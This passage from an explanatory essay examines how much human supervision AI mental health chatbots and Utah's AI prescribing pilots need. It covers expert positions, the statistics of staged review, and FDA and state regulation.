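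### Must a person always be involved?

When the American Academy of Arts and Sciences put this question to its contributors, Kleinman answered that a human must always be in the loop. Among his reasons were that nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias and that, as far as he knew, no study of real outcomes had shown AI to be effective and safe in mental health care. He also cited research in which AI systems did adequately on multiple-choice questions but not in conversations between doctors and patients.

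Kleinman's reasons don't fully support "always" requiring clinician supervision. If AI can't assess its own results fairly, outside experts should assess them, but that doesn't require a clinician to oversee each conversation. The lack of outcome evidence is a strong reason for supervision today, but that reason would weaken if good trials appeared. He also expects the technology to improve.

Jacobson would require almost the same supervision today but expects to relax it later. He thinks the level of oversight should depend on the evidence of safety and benefit, and that no generative AI can yet treat diagnosed mental health conditions safely on its own. The risks he lists include missed crises, harmful replies and unhealthy dependence. His caution carries some weight because he leads the Therabot project and would gain from a more optimistic answer. He wants regulators such as the FDA to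 set the requirements and enforce them through audits and mandatory reporting.

Supervised trials can provide some evidence about unsupervised use if staff record what the chatbot had already done each time they stepped in. For Therabot's 15 safety interventions, such a record could show how often the chatbot had asked about immediate danger and suggested a crisis line before staff intervened. If it had done both in all 15 cases, supervision added human contact, but if it had done both in only five, supervision also made up for missed responses in the other ten.

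Barron, a psychiatrist, thinks the amount of oversight should depend on the task. He would readily leave appointment booking and standard advice on sleep hygiene to AI, but wants significant oversight of definitive diagnoses. For each task, he would compare how well the AI and people do it. This is the most practical of the positions when data are scarce, because a company can test one narrow task long before it can test therapy as a whole.

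But the three-hour sleeper was using a sleep hygiene service, a low-risk task the company had picked, when he brought up a possible psychiatric emergency. Oversight can safely depend on the task only if somebody notices when a conversation has moved beyond it, and software is worst at noticing this when the new problem resembles the old one. Barron insists on clear protocols for when an AI should seek help, but a protocol would also miss a situation that nobody foresaw.

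The lawyer Hank Greely would require a human until there is solid evidence that AI alone does at least as well for some kinds of patients and treatments. He thinks people who promote AI should have to supply that evidence. He doesn't ask for perfection, since human decisions, like human driving, are often terrible too. He also can't rule out that AI would sometimes do better without "potentially interfering humans", and the diagnostic trials give that idea some support.

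Greely's rule is clear about what to do when data are missing, but it could require human supervision indefinitely. The rule of three implies that showing serious harm is rare takes tens of thousands of users, and a small non-profit could never pay to supervise that many. Regulators could reduce this burden by letting several organisations pool their results on the same model.

Levenson wants bots compared with human therapists because people tend to give dramatic failures too much weight and ignore how often such events happen anyway. He also asks whether a bot should sometimes monitor the therapist. Supervisors check the work of trainee therapists but rarely that of qualified ones, and a bot might detect signs of risk in recorded sessions that the therapist missed.

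A fair comparison of crisis rates between therapists' patients and wellness app users would be difficult. Therapists' patients are probably sicker, so they could have more crises even if their care were better. Researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to a therapist or an app.

None of the five positions puts a figure on the cost of no care. In Utah alone, a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet puts the number of residents without adequate access to behavioural health care at up to 500,000. An invented example shows why this matters. Say that a health service can afford a supervised chatbot for 1,000 people or an unsupervised one for 50,000, and that one user in ten gets clearly better with either:

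| | People who improve | Serious harm, if the unsupervised rate is 1 in 1,000 | Serious harm, if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 users | 100 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Unsupervised, 50,000 users | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |

Many people would accept the last column and hesitate over the one before it, but nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The benefit of one in ten is also uncertain, since the best evidence for it would come from supervised trials. The example also assumes that the other 49,000 people would otherwise do nothing, but many people already confide in general-purpose chatbots that no clinician supervises. Denying them a purpose-built chatbot may not get them more human care.

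### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a combination of Barron's and Jacobson's approaches. It lets companies use AI for a few narrow medical tasks and reduces human review as results accumulate. The state's AI office can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The system is much narrower than a therapy chatbot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it treats only adults, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. It uses face scans and structured clinical information to pick from approved treatment plans, so it can't make up a treatment.

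The pilot has three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. Accounts of the first and last stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians who decide independently in the first stage and monthly samples of 10 percent in the last. Physicians will also review every case that the AI escalates or in which the patient reports a side effect.

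To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The company had already reported more than 96 percent agreement before the pilot, so it could meet the target without improving. The test is also imprecise with only 100 patients. If physicians agree with exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent.

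Suppose Nolla does better than its target and physicians find no errors at all. By the rule of three, the results would leave these error rates open. The table includes another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medicines and must pass larger tests:

| Point reached with no errors found | Prescriptions checked | Highest error rate left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of first stage | 100 | 3% |
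| Nolla, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| Legion, end of first stage | 250 | 1.2% |
| Legion, end of second stage | 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |

A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions and would stop the bad ones, so this stage can show that the AI doesn't make frequent obvious mistakes, but not what happens when it prescribes alone. The first evidence of that comes from the second stage, when a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before the review. That delay is tolerable for mild acne but wouldn't be for advice to someone who is suicidal.

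Suppose that in the last stage the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 100 of them. If they find no errors, up to 3 percent of that month's prescriptions, or about 30, could still be wrong. Nine months with the same result would lower that limit to about 0.3 percent, but only if the software and the kinds of patients stayed the same.

All these limits assume that physicians spot every error. If automation bias makes them miss two-thirds of errors, each limit triples, and the true error rate could be as high as 9 percent even if physicians found no errors in the first stage. Physicians could reduce this problem by choosing a treatment before they see the AI's choice. Agreement would then mean that both had reached the same decision, whereas approval of a choice the physician has already seen may only mean that the physician saw no strong reason to object.

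A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a rash that looks like acne but needs different treatment, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 500 patients include no such case, so Nolla could pass both early stages without encountering one. In the last stage, a patient like this has about a one in ten chance of being in the sample, unless the AI escalates the case or the patient reports a side effect.

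In Utah's first pilot, Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. A separate threshold for each class is better than a single one for all drugs, because good results with blood-pressure tablets are little evidence that the AI will handle asthma inhalers well.

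Developers of mental health chatbots could count reviewed conversations by subject in the same way. A chatbot might pass its first 250 reviewed conversations about trouble falling asleep and then work with less supervision on that subject, while staff kept reading every conversation about medicines. A chatbot has no record in unforeseen situations, so by the same logic these should always get first-stage review, but that would work only if the chatbot could tell that a situation was new.

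The rules for Legion's AI show the value of planning for cases it shouldn't handle alone. According to the fact sheet, it must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks. Checking for mania makes sense because antidepressants can sometimes set it off. Legion also needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first stage and more than 99 percent in its second.

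Not everyone accepts that stages make these pilots safe. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the AI must escalate any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside established guidelines (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

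The reply was fair for the first phase, but the board's main worry was an AI renewing medicines without a clinician's oversight, which begins later. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that reported incidents, scored against physicians' decisions, ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring about renewals that clinicians review, but it provides little evidence yet about the later phases.

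The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed with Nolla's parent company, lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, so Nolla can't use it to start treating eczema. The company must have a plan for both known and potential risks, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output. This liability gives Nolla a financial reason, which many chatbot companies lack, to avoid missing cases.

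### Federal and state rules

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot started.

The FDA has not settled how it will treat such systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which suggests judging risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the first scale as running from giving information to acting with full autonomy. Risk rises along both scales. An AI that prescribes acne cream without a clinician is very independent, but the consequences of an error are fairly mild. A chatbot's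 wrong reply to a suicidal person could be fatal, even if the chatbot only talks and takes no action on the person's behalf.

The scales share the weakness of Barron's approach because they classify software by what it does. A chatbot that gives sleep lessons would rank low on both, even though it could be riskier for someone with mania. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports one suggestion that would help, which is to control software for patients more tightly than software for clinicians because patients are less able to recognise errors.

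The FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting less certainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Utah is doing roughly this. For mental health chatbots, the tradeoff would be worthwhile only if the monitoring could find failures that users don't report, and most companies haven't shown they can do that.

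For testing before release, the FDA describes a competency assessment loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The comparison with physicians fits with reducing supervision in steps, as hospitals do with junior doctors. But unlike a doctor's skills, a chatbot's may change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such updates and respond. It would be sensible to return a new model to an earlier stage of review until it has its own track record.

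The paper changed no rules and leaves open which generative AI products count as devices. The FDA stopped taking comments on it on 19 October 2026. Covington, a law firm, thinks formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA did not publish an action plan until 2021, and key guidance came years later. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that some of the ideas for monitoring products after release may need new legal powers.

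States have moved faster. In the Academy's report, Darcy lists several of their measures, including California's SB 243 and Illinois's HB 1806. The California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for one foreseen danger, by referring suicidal users to crisis services, but it doesn't require a person to read anything.

Illinois's law, in force since August 2025, comes much closer to Kleinman's position. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or holding therapeutic conversations with clients, and it requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. A company probably couldn't offer Therabot as therapy in Illinois even if clinicians read every conversation afterwards, as they did in the trial. Residents can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot not sold as therapy, so some may end up with less supervision than Therabot's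 users had.
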